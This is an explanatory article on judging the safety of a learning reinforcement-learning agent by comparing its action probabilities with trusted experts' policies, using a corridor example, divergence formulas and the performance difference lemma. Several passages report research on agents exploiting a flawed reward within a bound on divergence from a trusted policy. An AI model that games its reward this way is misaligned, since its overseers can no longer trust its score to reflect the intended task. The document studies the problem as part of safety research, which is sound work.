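# Judging the Safety of a Learning Agent by Comparing Its Policy with Experts' Policies on Its Own Trajectory

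## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and observing the results. Its uses include robots, driving software and industrial control, where a program that has not yet learned its task can damage property or injure people. One way to judge whether such a program behaves safely while it learns is to compare it with a person or system already trusted to act safely. In each situation the program reaches, the evaluator measures how far its behavior departs from what the trusted person or system would do.

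The learning program is the *agent* and the trusted party is the *expert*, also called a mentor, teacher, advisor or supervisor. The expert can be a person but is often another program. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), for instance, the experts are hand-engineered controllers of the kind a plant might already use.

### States, policies and costs

At each time step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running a policy once produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in that run.

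The standard mathematical model of this setting is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a *reward*, a number that scores progress on the task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Some theoretical work drops that assumption. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) defines a policy over the agent's whole history instead of its current state.

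A second number, the *cost*, represents harm. In the constrained version of the model, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses as its common frame, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its costs within some limit. Designers choose what counts as a cost, so any harm they did not think of is left out. The tasks that *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides for testing safe learning methods include a fixed cost for each step above a speed limit and a cost that grows as a walker's foot lands deeper inside a hazard zone.

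Suppose a robot has to walk a corridor 100 steps long, with a drop along one side. At every step it has three actions. *Forward* takes it one step ahead along the middle of the corridor, returning it to the middle if it had strayed. *Drift* takes it one step ahead along the lip of the drop, where it falls one time in a thousand. *Step off* takes it over the edge. The only penalty is 1 for a fall, and a robot that has fallen stays at the bottom for the rest of its 100 steps. The state is therefore how far along the robot is, and whether it is in the middle, on the lip or at the bottom. An expert who has walked this corridor many times acts the same way at every point of it. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

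| Action | Chance of a fall | Expert's probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 0.999 |
| Drift | 0.001 | 0.000999 |
| Step off | 1 | 0.000001 |

The expert's chance of falling is about two in a million per step, which comes to roughly one run in 5,000.

### Why judge an agent that is still learning

An agent that starts out knowing nothing has to *explore*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't look best given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. These actions can be dangerous because the agent doesn't understand their consequences well. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

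If a corridor robot picks among its three actions at random, it has a one in three chance of falling off at each step. Fewer than two in a hundred such robots are still walking after ten steps. A common method, called epsilon-greedy, has the agent usually take the action it currently thinks is best, but take a random one on a small share of steps. Even if the robot has already learned that forward is best and acts at random on only one step in twenty, on a long walk it still falls in about four runs out of five. Amodei and colleagues object that methods like this make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations.

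García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent learning by trial and error without prior knowledge must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. In a video game the agent loses some points, but a helicopter is destroyed. A good policy at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the agent learned safely. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call finding a good policy futile if the agent causes irreparable damage on the way. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also separate performance from safety. A learner may perform poorly for a while, but it must stay safe in every episode, or run of training.

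Engineers forbid some dangerous actions in advance, which works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded manoeuvre that takes over whenever it gets too close to the ground. In the corridor, if the designer forbids stepping off but doesn't consider drifting, the robot may drift all the way, and a robot that does so falls in nearly one run in ten. The designer lacks a way for the agent to learn about an action without trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) suggests that this unsolved modelling question may be why there is so little theory about irreversible costs.

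### Counting violations

Researchers usually judge an agent's safety without an expert, by running the agent and adding up the costs. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, call a policy safe if its cost per episode stays below 25, and they apply this test to the final trained policy.

A test at the end of training does not measure the damage done along the way, so Tomilin and colleagues also measure how far each method overshot the limit while it was learning. The two measures can give very different results. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to keep its speed down, all four methods compared on this measure finished within the limit, but three had broken it during training. For one of those three, the average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. On two navigation tasks, every method broke the limit noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent must first discover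 which behaviours are unsafe, which is the explanation García and Fernández would predict.

A plain total of the costs lets low cost at some steps offset high cost at others. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) avoids this by counting only the excess at each step. A total also hides whether the costly steps are consecutive. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with two trajectories that enter a forbidden zone and accumulate similar total costs. The longest unbroken run of costly steps is eight in one and three in the other. Eckel et al. regard the longer run as worse, both because prolonged violation does more harm than an occasional lapse and because an agent deep in the zone learns little about where its boundary lies.

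Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps, works as follows. For each trajectory $\tau$ in a batch $D$ of training runs, take the longest unbroken stretch of costly steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divide it by the trajectory's length $l_\tau$. Keep the worst value in the batch,

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},$$

and average over batches. On the hardest of their test tasks, two algorithms called CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per training step, 0.11. In the last third of training, though, CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC 0.50, so in its bad episodes WCSAC was spending something like half the episode in one continuous violation. Oddly, WCSAC ended up with the safer policy of the two, at a cost of 0.01 per episode against 8.28 for CPO, where the limit was 5. These are averages over three training runs, so the exact figures deserve little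 weight. But the case does show that safety during learning and safety afterwards can come apart in either direction.

The measure can fail to detect an unsafe policy, as Eckel and colleagues point out. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, got the lowest score in the last third of training, 0.19, by taking the shortest path straight through the forbidden zone in episode after episode. Its policy was unsafe, but its violations were brief. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the measure together with the ordinary cost curve.

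*CSPO* (2026) also reports how often the average cost exceeds the limit and how long the agent takes to get back under it. The first measure leaves out the first 30% of training, which seems strange because Eckel and colleagues found that algorithms that learn only from their latest runs had their longest violations early in training.

Refinements of this kind still count a violation only after it has happened. That hardly matters for a speed limit in a simulator, but in the corridor the count stays at zero until the robot has fallen, and there is never more than one costly step in a row. The count can also stay at zero for a long time by luck. A robot that drifts at every step has a better than one in three chance of finishing ten full runs without a fall, and its record would then be identical to the expert's.

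### The expert's policy as a yardstick

Suppose the robot is halfway along the corridor, on the lip, and its current policy there is forward with probability 0.6, drift with 0.3 and step off with 0.1. It has not fallen. Its violation count is zero. Yet anyone who can put the two policies side by side at that state sees that the robot gives one chance in ten to an action to which the expert gives one in a million. The warning is available before the step. (Turning two lists of probabilities into a single distance takes a choice among several formulas, but here any sensible one would show a gap.)

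This is an *own-state comparison*, which compares the two policies at the states the agent itself reaches. An *expert-state comparison* instead uses the states the expert reached in recorded runs. Using recordings is easier, since nobody has to consult the expert again. But the corridor expert is on the lip at about one step in a thousand, so ten recorded runs contain about one such step, while a robot that drifts spends its whole walk on the lip. Judging the robot where it is requires knowing what the expert would do there. Plaut and colleagues get this information by letting the agent *query* the expert, who then shows the action they would take in the agent's current state.

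Comparing the agent with experts is attractive because it requires little of the experts. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their approach with one in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions. The overseer has to recognise each catastrophe as it approaches, whereas an expert mentor only has to know a safe action. Nobody has to list the harms, because the experts' habits already reflect them, including harms that the designer's cost function leaves out. Ebtekar and Cohen want their agent to perform well without doing anything that all of its mentors would avoid.

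The standard of comparison includes the expert's own faults. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), which has an expert take over from a learning driver, gives a bound on the probability of failure during training, and one term in that bound is the expert's own probability of failure at each step.

A less obvious difficulty is that a departure from the expert's policy is not necessarily harmful. It may even be an improvement, which is usually the reason for training an agent. García and Fernández assume that their safe baseline policy is suboptimal, since otherwise there would be no point in learning. So the agent is supposed to depart from the expert's policy somewhere, and a judge who treats every departure as dangerous will end up with a copy of the expert. The judge needs to know which departures matter, and that depends on whether "safe" refers to the next action,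 the present policy or the whole run.

### Action, policy or run

The comparison is most direct when it is used to judge whether the agent's next action is safe. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how earlier systems with learned experts decided when to intervene. Some intervened when the expert's policy gave the agent's action a low probability, others when the expert's estimate of future outcomes rated the action unsafe, and others when the action was far from the expert's own. All these tests assume that the expert's policy is reliable in every state where it is applied. The probability test also fails to distinguish degrees of danger. In the corridor example, a rule that flags any action the expert takes less than 1% of the time flags both drifting and stepping off, although one is a thousand times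 as dangerous as the other.

*Is the present policy safe?* This question covers every run the policy might produce. García and Fernández define risk as the probability that a run starting from a given state, under a given policy, ends in an error state, where the agent or something else comes to harm. A single drift is 99.9% safe, but the policy of always drifting has a risk of about 9.5%, because small chances add up over 100 steps. Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, argue that in many applications it is more natural to define safety over whole trajectories than over single actions, and they call a policy safe if its summed cost stays under a threshold. Agreement with the experts at one state therefore shows very little about whether the policy is safe. An expert comparison needs to include the agent's departures from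 the experts at all the states the policy leads to, and a rough idea of how much each one adds to the risk. The answer also goes out of date with every update to the policy.

An average over runs can also mislead, because it doesn't show how many runs were unsafe. One robot might spend exactly one step on the lip in every run, while another spends all 100 steps there in one run out of a hundred and never touches it in the rest. Both average one step on the lip per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that limiting expected total cost is not equivalent to requiring the whole trajectory to stay inside a safe set with high probability. Wachi and colleagues set out a one-way link between the two: the probability of touching an unsafe state can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding that expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps at least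 99% of runs free of unsafe steps, but an expected number of 1 guarantees nothing about the share of such runs.

*Was the whole run safe?* This question concerns one trajectory that has already happened, and the violation count is the right tool for establishing whether harm occurred. The comparison adds a record of the risks the agent took. A robot that drifted the whole way and arrived intact has no violations, but it took 100 actions that the expert almost never takes, so its policy is bad even though the run ended well. About once in 5,000 runs, the expert will walk forward almost the whole way and still fall at the end.

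Even a complete record of this kind takes each state as given. When the agent is on the lip at step 60, the expert's policy shows how to continue from there, but not whether the expert would have been there. In some states, such as the bottom of the drop, nothing the expert could do would help. Ebtekar and Cohen list a version of this problem among the limitations of their guarantee. The guarantee depends on the mentors never causing a bad event, even though each mentor has to start from whatever the other policies have already done.

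## How to measure the difference between two policies at one state

A robot whose policy assigns a 10% probability to stepping off a drop is far from a careful expert by any formula. When the differences are smaller, which of two agents is closer to the expert can depend on the formula researchers use.

An example with a much clumsier expert in the corridor shows this in round numbers. The robot is about to take the last step of its walk, so a fall now is the only harm left to count. As before, drifting causes a fall one time in a thousand, and stepping off always causes one.

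| | Forward | Drift | Step off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Agent B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Agent A drifts about twice as often as the expert but steps off no more often. Agent B steps off five times as often as the expert. Agent C always walks forward, which makes it safer than the expert. A measure of safety should therefore rank B as the least safe. In the formulas below, $e(a)$ and $\pi(a)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the agent give to action $a$ in this state.

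### Comparing actions

The simplest check is whether the agent and the expert choose the same action. Over many steps, the share of mismatches is the *disagreement rate*. If both draw their actions independently, its expected value is

$$1 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,e(a).$$

This method only requires the expert to name an action. But an expert who varies their actions will often disagree with a perfect copy of themselves. Two independent draws from the expert's policy above differ 18.2% of the time. Agent B differs from the expert 18.5% of the time, so its extra steps off the edge barely raise the disagreement rate. Comparing only the most likely actions removes the noise, but then all three agents agree with the expert perfectly, because each policy's most likely action is forward.

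Steering angles and motor forces almost never match exactly, so for continuous actions an evaluator uses a distance such as $\lVert a_\pi - a_e \rVert$. The evaluator has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as one unit of braking. Worse, the distance can favour a compromise that the expert would never choose. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Suppose the driver steers 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. An agent that goes straight ahead hits the obstacle, yet its average squared distance from the driver's actions is only 900, compared with 1,800 for an agent that always steers 30 degrees left.

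### Comparing probabilities

When the expert is a program, an evaluator can often read off its probabilities and compare the two policies in full. *Total variation* adds up the differences and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a) - e(a)|.$$

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum without the factor of one half. Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. Agent B's value is 0.04, so the probability it gives to any action is within four percentage points of the expert's. Agent A's value is 0.10, which makes A look worse. But the formula treats a shift in probability from forward to drifting the same as an equal shift from forward to stepping off.

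Total variation also doesn't reflect proportional changes in an action's probability. The careful expert of the original corridor steps off once in a million steps. An agent that shifts one percentage point from forward to stepping off does so about 10,000 times as often, yet its total variation from that expert is only 0.01. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that an agent that maximises its score within a fixed total variation of a trusted policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the score. If the score is flawed, the agent uses all of the permitted variation to exploit the flaw, even when the evaluator knows the trusted policy exactly.

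*Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, compares ratios of probabilities. It has two directions:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, e) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{e(a)}, \qquad D(e \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a e(a)\ln\frac{e(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

$D(\pi \| e)$ is the average evidence, in *nats* if the logarithms are natural, that one of the agent's actions gives an observer that the agent chose it and the expert didn't. Because it averages over the agent's actions, it is sensitive to a dangerous action that the agent takes and the expert almost never does. For the agent that steps off 10,000 times too often, $D(\pi \| e)$ is 0.082 nats, while $D(e \| \pi)$ is only 0.010 because it averages over the expert's actions and the expert hardly ever steps off. $D(e \| \pi)$ heavily penalises leaving out something the expert does, so it is infinite for agent C, whose only fault is that it never drifts or steps off.

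*f-GAIL* (2020) describes the same contrast in imitation learning, where minimising $D(e \| \pi)$ makes the learner cover all of the expert's habits and minimising $D(\pi \| e)$ lets it settle on one. Ke and colleagues tried this on a task with one state and three actions, in which the expert chose the first two actions equally often and never chose the third. Of the available policies, minimising $D(e \| \pi)$ selected one that mixed all three actions, while minimising $D(\pi \| e)$ selected one that always took the same one of the expert's two actions. For judging safety, $D(\pi \| e)$ is the better choice.

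KL isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, though, because two policies can each have a small divergence from a third while one has a large divergence from the other. Cohen and colleagues show this with an expert who never takes a certain action and a model of the expert that gives that action a tiny probability. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, and the expert's divergence from the model is tiny. But the agent's divergence from the real expert, $D(\pi \| e)$, is infinite because the agent gives some probability to an action the expert never takes.

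*Hellinger distance* avoids infinities by comparing square roots:

$$D_H^2(\pi, e) = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{\pi(a)} - \sqrt{e(a)}\right)^2.$$

The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2 (some authors halve it), and the order of the two policies makes no difference. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) applies it to the learner's and expert's distributions over whole runs. The learner picks, from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the one under which the expert's recorded actions are most likely. After $n$ recorded runs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance between learner and expert is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For 1,000 candidates, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.02. This is a strong result for imitation, but it still allows the learner to do something in nearly 2% of runs that the expert never does.

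*Chi-squared divergence* divides each squared difference by the expert's probability, $\sum_a (\pi(a)-e(a))^2/e(a)$, so it penalizes actions that the expert rarely takes more heavily than KL does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that it often prevented agents from exploiting a flawed reward better than KL did.

Here is the worked example under every measure, with the change in the chance of a fall underneath.

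| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 26.3% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| $D(\pi \Vert e)$, nats | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.105 |
| $D(e \Vert \pi)$, nats | 0.039 | 0.037 | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0214 | 0.0211 | 0.103 |
| Chi-squared | 0.122 | 0.178 | 0.111 |
| Added chance of a fall | +0.0001 | +0.0400 | −0.0101 |

$D(\pi \| e)$ is nearly the same for A and B, and twice as large for the safest agent. Only chi-squared ranks the agents correctly, and it does so by luck. If drifting were the deadly action and stepping off were nearly harmless, A would be the dangerous agent, but every number in the table except the last row would stay the same. No formula that uses only the probabilities can therefore rank the agents correctly in both corridors.

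The problem also appeared in a simulation of blood glucose control, where *Correlated Proxies* found that policies with similar action probabilities produced vastly different glucose levels in the patient. In that simulation, comparing how often each policy reached each state and action worked better. But that comparison can also fail. In four small grid worlds, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited a flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. It tested whether a penalty of any size on distance from the safe policy would rank the true-reward policy first. In many cases none did, because a penalty large enough to stop the exploiting policy from ranking first also stopped the true-reward policy.

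### Would the expert ever do this?

An evaluator can also set the agent's probabilities aside and look up how likely the expert was to take the action the agent has just chosen. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* uses this number as its score of agreement. It accepts an action if it belongs to the set

$$\mathcal{A}_\eta = \{a : e(a) \geq \eta\},$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that the designer picks. The choice can reverse the verdict. With $\eta$ at 0.05 the test accepts drifting, so it rejects 1% of A's actions and 5% of B's. With $\eta$ at 0.10 it rejects drifting too, and A fails on 20% of its actions against B's 10%.

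Xue and colleagues write a similar test the other way round, as the average log-probability that the agent gives to the expert's actions. This equals $-D(e \| \pi)$ minus a term that depends only on the expert, so it has the same blind spot for actions the agent takes and the expert doesn't.

If the designer lowers $\eta$ until only actions of probability zero fail, the test is whether the expert would ever take the action. The agent can then prefer different actions from the expert, as long as it takes only actions the expert might take. This fits how people often think about safety. For example, a new driver may be slower or faster than the instructor, but shouldn't do anything the instructor would never do. For a finite list of actions, this is the same as testing whether $D(\pi \| e)$ is finite. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation partly for this reason, since an outcome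 impossible under the trusted policy stays impossible under any policy at a finite divergence from it.

The test is weak when the expert makes mistakes. In the example, the expert steps off 1% of the time, so agent B passes, and so would an agent that stepped off every time. The test is also hard to apply from recordings of the expert. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) mentions an earlier agent that takes an action in a state only if it has seen the expert take it there. This rule works in a small world where states recur, but it permits no action in a new state, and in a larger world the agent may never see the same state twice.

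### Weighting each action by its harm

To rank A, B and C correctly, the evaluator needs to know what each action leads to. Let $C_e(a)$ be the expected future harm if the agent takes action $a$ now and the expert acts from then on. The *cost of a departure* is how much a departing action raises that expected harm above what it would be with the expert acting throughout. Averaged over the agent's actions, this gives

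$$\Delta = \sum_a \left[\pi(a) - e(a)\right] C_e(a).$$

In the last step of the corridor, $C_e$ is the probability of a fall, which is 0.01009 for the expert, 0.01019 for A and 0.05005 for B. The last row of the table lists each policy's probability minus the expert's. B's difference is about 400 times A's, and C's is negative because C is safer than the expert. An ordinary distance can't be negative, so it can't show whether a policy is safer or less safe than the expert.

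Xue and colleagues use this idea with rewards in place of harm. Their value-based test compares the return the expert would get from the current state with the return if the agent acts once and the expert then continues. The agent's action fails only if it lowers the return by more than a set amount. In their example, a car is stuck behind a slow vehicle, and the agent starts to overtake where the expert would stay behind. Overtaking would fail every time under a test that compares actions, so the agent would never get to do it. The value-based test allows it if the expert could finish the manoeuvre with a good result. In their driving simulations, training with the value-based test led to fewer crashes and lane departures than training with the test from *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, whether the expert was good, middling or poor.

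To account for safety, Xue and colleagues subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. A large enough gain in speed can then offset some extra danger, and their bound on training cost includes a term for this tradeoff. A judge who cares only about safety should use the cost alone.

The weighting requires someone to list the harms, which using experts otherwise avoids, and any harm missing from the cost function is missing from $C_e$. A clumsy expert makes departures look less harmful, too. In this example, the expert on the first of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of surviving the other 99, so stepping off at once adds little more than a third as much expected harm as stepping off on the last step. It seems sensible to report the weighted difference alongside $D(\pi \| e)$, which at least responds to rare actions whose harm nobody anticipated.

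### Several experts

Most work on imitation uses one expert, according to the survey *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026). When several experts disagree, the evaluator has to decide what to compare the agent with. The obvious choice is the nearest expert, because if one competent driver would do what the agent is doing, it should be fine. The distance is then $\min_k d(\pi, e_k)$, where $d$ is any of the distances above and $e_k$ is the policy of expert $k$.

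Ke and colleagues use demonstrations that avoid a tree by turning left or right, and a small variation on their example shows the problem with measuring an agent's distance from the nearest expert at each state. A car is heading straight for a tree ten steps away. Each action moves it one notch left or right, and it must be at least four notches to either side when it reaches the tree. One expert always steers left and the other always steers right, so both get past. An agent that alternates between left and right matches one of the experts at every step, so its distance from the nearest expert is always zero, but it hits the tree.

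Averaging the experts' probabilities doesn't help, because the average assigns left and right a probability of 0.5 each. An agent that tosses a coin at every step matches the average but hits the tree about two times in three, while an agent that copies the left-hand expert has a total variation of 0.5 from the average. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, also note that a fixed mixture of experts can perform badly even if only one expert is bad.

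The yes-or-no test extends naturally to a group. Ebtekar and Cohen write it as the set of actions that every expert gives probability zero,

$$\{a : e_k(a \mid h) = 0 \text{ for every expert } k\},$$

where $h$ is the history so far. The alternating car passes this test too, since some expert approves of each turn. Their guarantee doesn't rule out the crash either, because it relies on experts who never cause one. When the car is three steps from the tree and one notch to the left, the right-hand expert steers it straight into the trunk.

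Stricter rules have the opposite fault. Cheng and colleagues point out that multiplying the experts' probabilities together fails for two experts who never vary their actions. In the tree example, both left and right get zero. Taking the lowest probability that any expert gives has the same result. Cohen and colleagues use that minimum for several plausible models of a single expert, and their agent can ask for help when too little probability is left.

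An evaluator could instead compare the agent with the same expert for the whole run. The alternating car differs from each expert on half of its steps, so adding up the differences over the run reveals the switching. But sometimes an agent should switch. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) gives the example of learning from three drivers, one skilled on highways, one in cities and one off-road. It describes several ways to combine their answers, including picking an expert at random, taking the majority's choice, and using only the experts who are confident in the current state. The last method suits the three drivers well but doesn't help with the tree, where both experts are confident and right.

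What the tree calls for is a rule that looks ahead. Cheng and colleagues analyse the policy that follows, in each state, the expert with the highest value there:

$$k_s = \arg\max_k V^k(s),$$

where $V^k(s)$ is the total reward that expert $k$ would be expected to collect from state $s$ onwards. They prove that this policy does at least as well as every expert from every state. The argument is short. Following the best expert for one step, and then sticking with that expert, achieves that expert's value. Choosing again at the next state can only raise the value, or leave it the same, because the current expert is still among the options. Repeating this at every step gives the result.

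For the car, let the value be 1 if the expert would clear the tree and 0 if not. At first the experts tie, so the agent may alternate between them. Four steps from the tree and in the centre, it can still pass on either side. If it then turns left, only the left-hand expert can clear the tree, so the rule selects that expert from then on.

Switching between experts can work far better than following any single one. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) describes a world with one expert who always goes left and one who always goes right. Neither collects more than 2 points, however long the run, but an agent that follows whichever expert has the higher value at its current state collects one point at every step. In the paper's experiments with simulated robot arms, switching between two trained policies on a new task always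 did at least as well as the better of the two, and sometimes completed a task that neither could.

The rule is more fragile than the guarantee suggests. Hussing and colleagues give an example in which the experts' values tie at the start, and how the agent breaks the tie determines whether it earns nothing or nearly the maximum. In another example, a tiny error in the estimated values has the same effect. Neither example contradicts the guarantee, because each expert alone would have earned next to nothing from that starting state.

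*Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) and *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) both stress that the values are usually unknown. Cheng and colleagues estimate them by letting the agent act up to a random step, having an expert finish the run, and recording the reward. This is practical for ordinary rewards, but it would take very many runs if the value is meant to capture a one-in-5,000 accident.

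Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, handle disagreement between experts by treating their behaviour as evidence about what matters. They keep every reward function under which each expert's behaviour is close to optimal, then choose the policy with the best worst-case result across those functions. In their example, an expert takes the top route, worth 100 points under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. If experts may fall up to 25 points short of the best possible result, both reward functions remain plausible, and the agent should take the bottom route. An evaluator who compared the agent's actions with the expert's would count that choice as a complete departure from the expert's policy.

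## How disagreement along a trajectory adds up to harm

The weighted difference $\Delta$ compares the agent with the expert at one state. If the evaluator adds up these differences over the states the agent itself reaches, the sum is exact. It neither misses harm nor counts it twice, even though the agent's choice at one state affects which states it meets later. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for rewards in tasks with no fixed end, and researchers now call the result the performance difference lemma. The version below is for harm over a run of fixed length and follows a proof by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

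To keep the arithmetic simple, the corridor expert in this section always walks forward and never falls, so all of the robot's risk is excess risk.

### Replacing the expert one step at a time

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run and $J(\pi)$ the expected total harm of a run under policy $\pi$. Now imagine mixed runs in which the agent chooses the first $k$ actions and the expert chooses the rest, and let $J_k$ be their expected harm. Then $J_0$ is the expert's harm $J(e)$, $J_T$ is the agent's harm $J(\pi)$, and

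$$J(\pi) - J(e) = (J_1 - J_0) + (J_2 - J_1) + \dots + (J_T - J_{T-1}),$$

because everything in between cancels.

Take one of these brackets, $J_t - J_{t-1}$. In both mixed runs the agent chooses the first $t-1$ actions, so both reach step $t$ with the same probability of being in each state and the same expected harm so far. In both, the expert acts from step $t+1$ onwards. The only difference is who chooses the action at step $t$. If the state there is $s$, putting the agent in the expert's place changes the expected harm by the weighted difference at that state,

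$$\Delta_t(s) = \sum_a \left[\pi(a \mid s) - e(a \mid s)\right] C_e^t(s,a),$$

where $C_e^t$ counts the harm from step $t$ to the end of the run. Averaging over $d_\pi^t$, the distribution of states the agent reaches at step $t$, and adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi) - J(e) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\left[\Delta_t(s)\right].$$

The sum is exact even though each term is calculated as if the expert were about to take over, which never happens. Kakade and Langford's proof shows why by following a single run. Suppose an observer keeps a forecast of the run's total harm, always assuming that the expert acts from now on. The forecast starts at $J(e)$ and ends at the harm that actually happened. Each time the agent acts instead, the observer corrects the forecast, by $\Delta_t$ on average. These corrections must add up to the difference between the first forecast and the actual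 harm.

A single term can therefore be far smaller than the total risk. If a robot drifts on its first step and can't get off the lip again, it drifts all the way. The term for that first departure is only 0.001, because the expert would have walked straight back to the middle. The robot's actual risk is 9.5%, and the rest comes from the 99 later terms, each slightly below 0.001 because the robot may already have fallen. An evaluator who counted only the first departure would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 95.

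By contrast, when the robot steps off the edge, all the harm is counted at that step. Every later term is zero because nothing the robot does at the bottom makes things worse. An evaluator who started the sum after the fall would therefore find no fault with the agent.

### From a disagreement rate to a bound on risk

To compute the sum exactly, the evaluator needs $C_e$ at every state the agent visits. Often the most they have is the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ at the agent's own states and a ceiling $u$ on the cost of any one departure. Each step then adds at most $u\varepsilon$, so

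$$J(\pi) - J(e) \leq uT\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the robot disagrees with the expert on 2% of its 100 steps, or two expected departures per run. If every departure is a drift, $u$ is 0.001 and the excess risk of a fall is at most 0.2%. If the lip is icy and half of all drifts end in a fall, $u$ is 0.5 and the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

The bound becomes useless in the icy corridor because the disagreement rate, like any average over runs, hides how the departures are spread. Here are two robots with the same 2% rate:

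| Chance of a fall per run | Two drifts in every run | 100 drifts in one run out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry lip, a drift falls 1 time in 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| Icy lip, a drift falls 1 time in 2 | 75% | 2% |

The pattern of departures from the experts' policies hardly matters when each departure does little harm, and the bound is then close to the actual harm. But an evaluator can infer almost nothing about the total harm from the rate of departures alone when each one does a lot of harm.

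A single ceiling also wastes information if some kinds of departure are riskier than others. If a robot can step off the edge as well as drift, then $u = 1$, and a 2% disagreement rate gives a bound of 200%. Counting each kind separately gives a tighter bound. If the robot makes 1.99 expected drifts and 0.01 expected steps off the edge per run, its excess risk is at most $1.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1$, or about 1.2%, and five-sixths of that comes from the steps off the edge, which are only one in 200 departures.

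### Measuring on the expert's states instead

Recorded runs of the corridor expert contain only states in the middle, so a robot trained on them has never seen the lip. Suppose it drifts from the middle on one step in a thousand and, once on the lip, drifts for the rest of the walk. Its disagreement rate on the expert's states is 0.1%. Ignoring falls, it spends an average of 4.9 of its 100 steps on the lip, so the rate on its own states is nearly 5%. In a corridor twice as long, it spends an average of 18.8 steps there, almost four times as many. If it returned to the middle after each drift, it would average 0.1 steps on the lip in the first corridor and 0.2 in the second.

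Researchers call this *compounding error*. One mistake takes the agent to a state the recordings don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the run length. If the cost per step is at most 1 and the agent errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, then

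$$J(\pi) \leq J(e) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The agent has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. If each step on the lip counts as one unit of harm, the bound for the 100-step corridor is 10. This is about twice the true figure, because a mistake halfway along spoils only the second half. For some tasks the agent's extra harm does grow as $T^2\varepsilon$, so a better analysis of the same error rate could not remove the square.

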